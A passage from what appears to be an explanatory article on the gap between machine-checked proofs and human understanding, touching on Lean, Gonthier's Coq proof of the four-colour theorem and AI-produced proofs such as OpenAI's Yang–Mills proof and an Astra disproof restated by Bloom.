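are x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A mathematician can find them with a technique called continued fractions, while a computer can simply try every value of y in turn. Either way, anyone can confirm the equation by multiplying. But the multiplication gives no clue to where the numbers came from or how to solve the next equation of this kind.

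Lean checks that a step is valid, but not that it is useful. It will accept a true lemma that the rest of the proof never uses. So a model searching for a proof needs another way to tell which valid steps lead towards the result. People reading the finished proof may have to work out for themselves which steps contain the main idea.

In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, another system for checking proofs. This gave mathematicians very strong grounds to trust the result, but no short explanation of why four colours are enough. The physicists who accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof without fully understanding it were in a similar position. By contrast, Bloom restated one of Astra's disproofs in a way he found more natural. People can sometimes come to understand a machine-checked proof this way, but someone has to work out the restatement.

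Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, fixed rules seldom settle whether a step is sound. A program could check every sum in a city's bus plan, but the planner would still have to make the value judgments herself.
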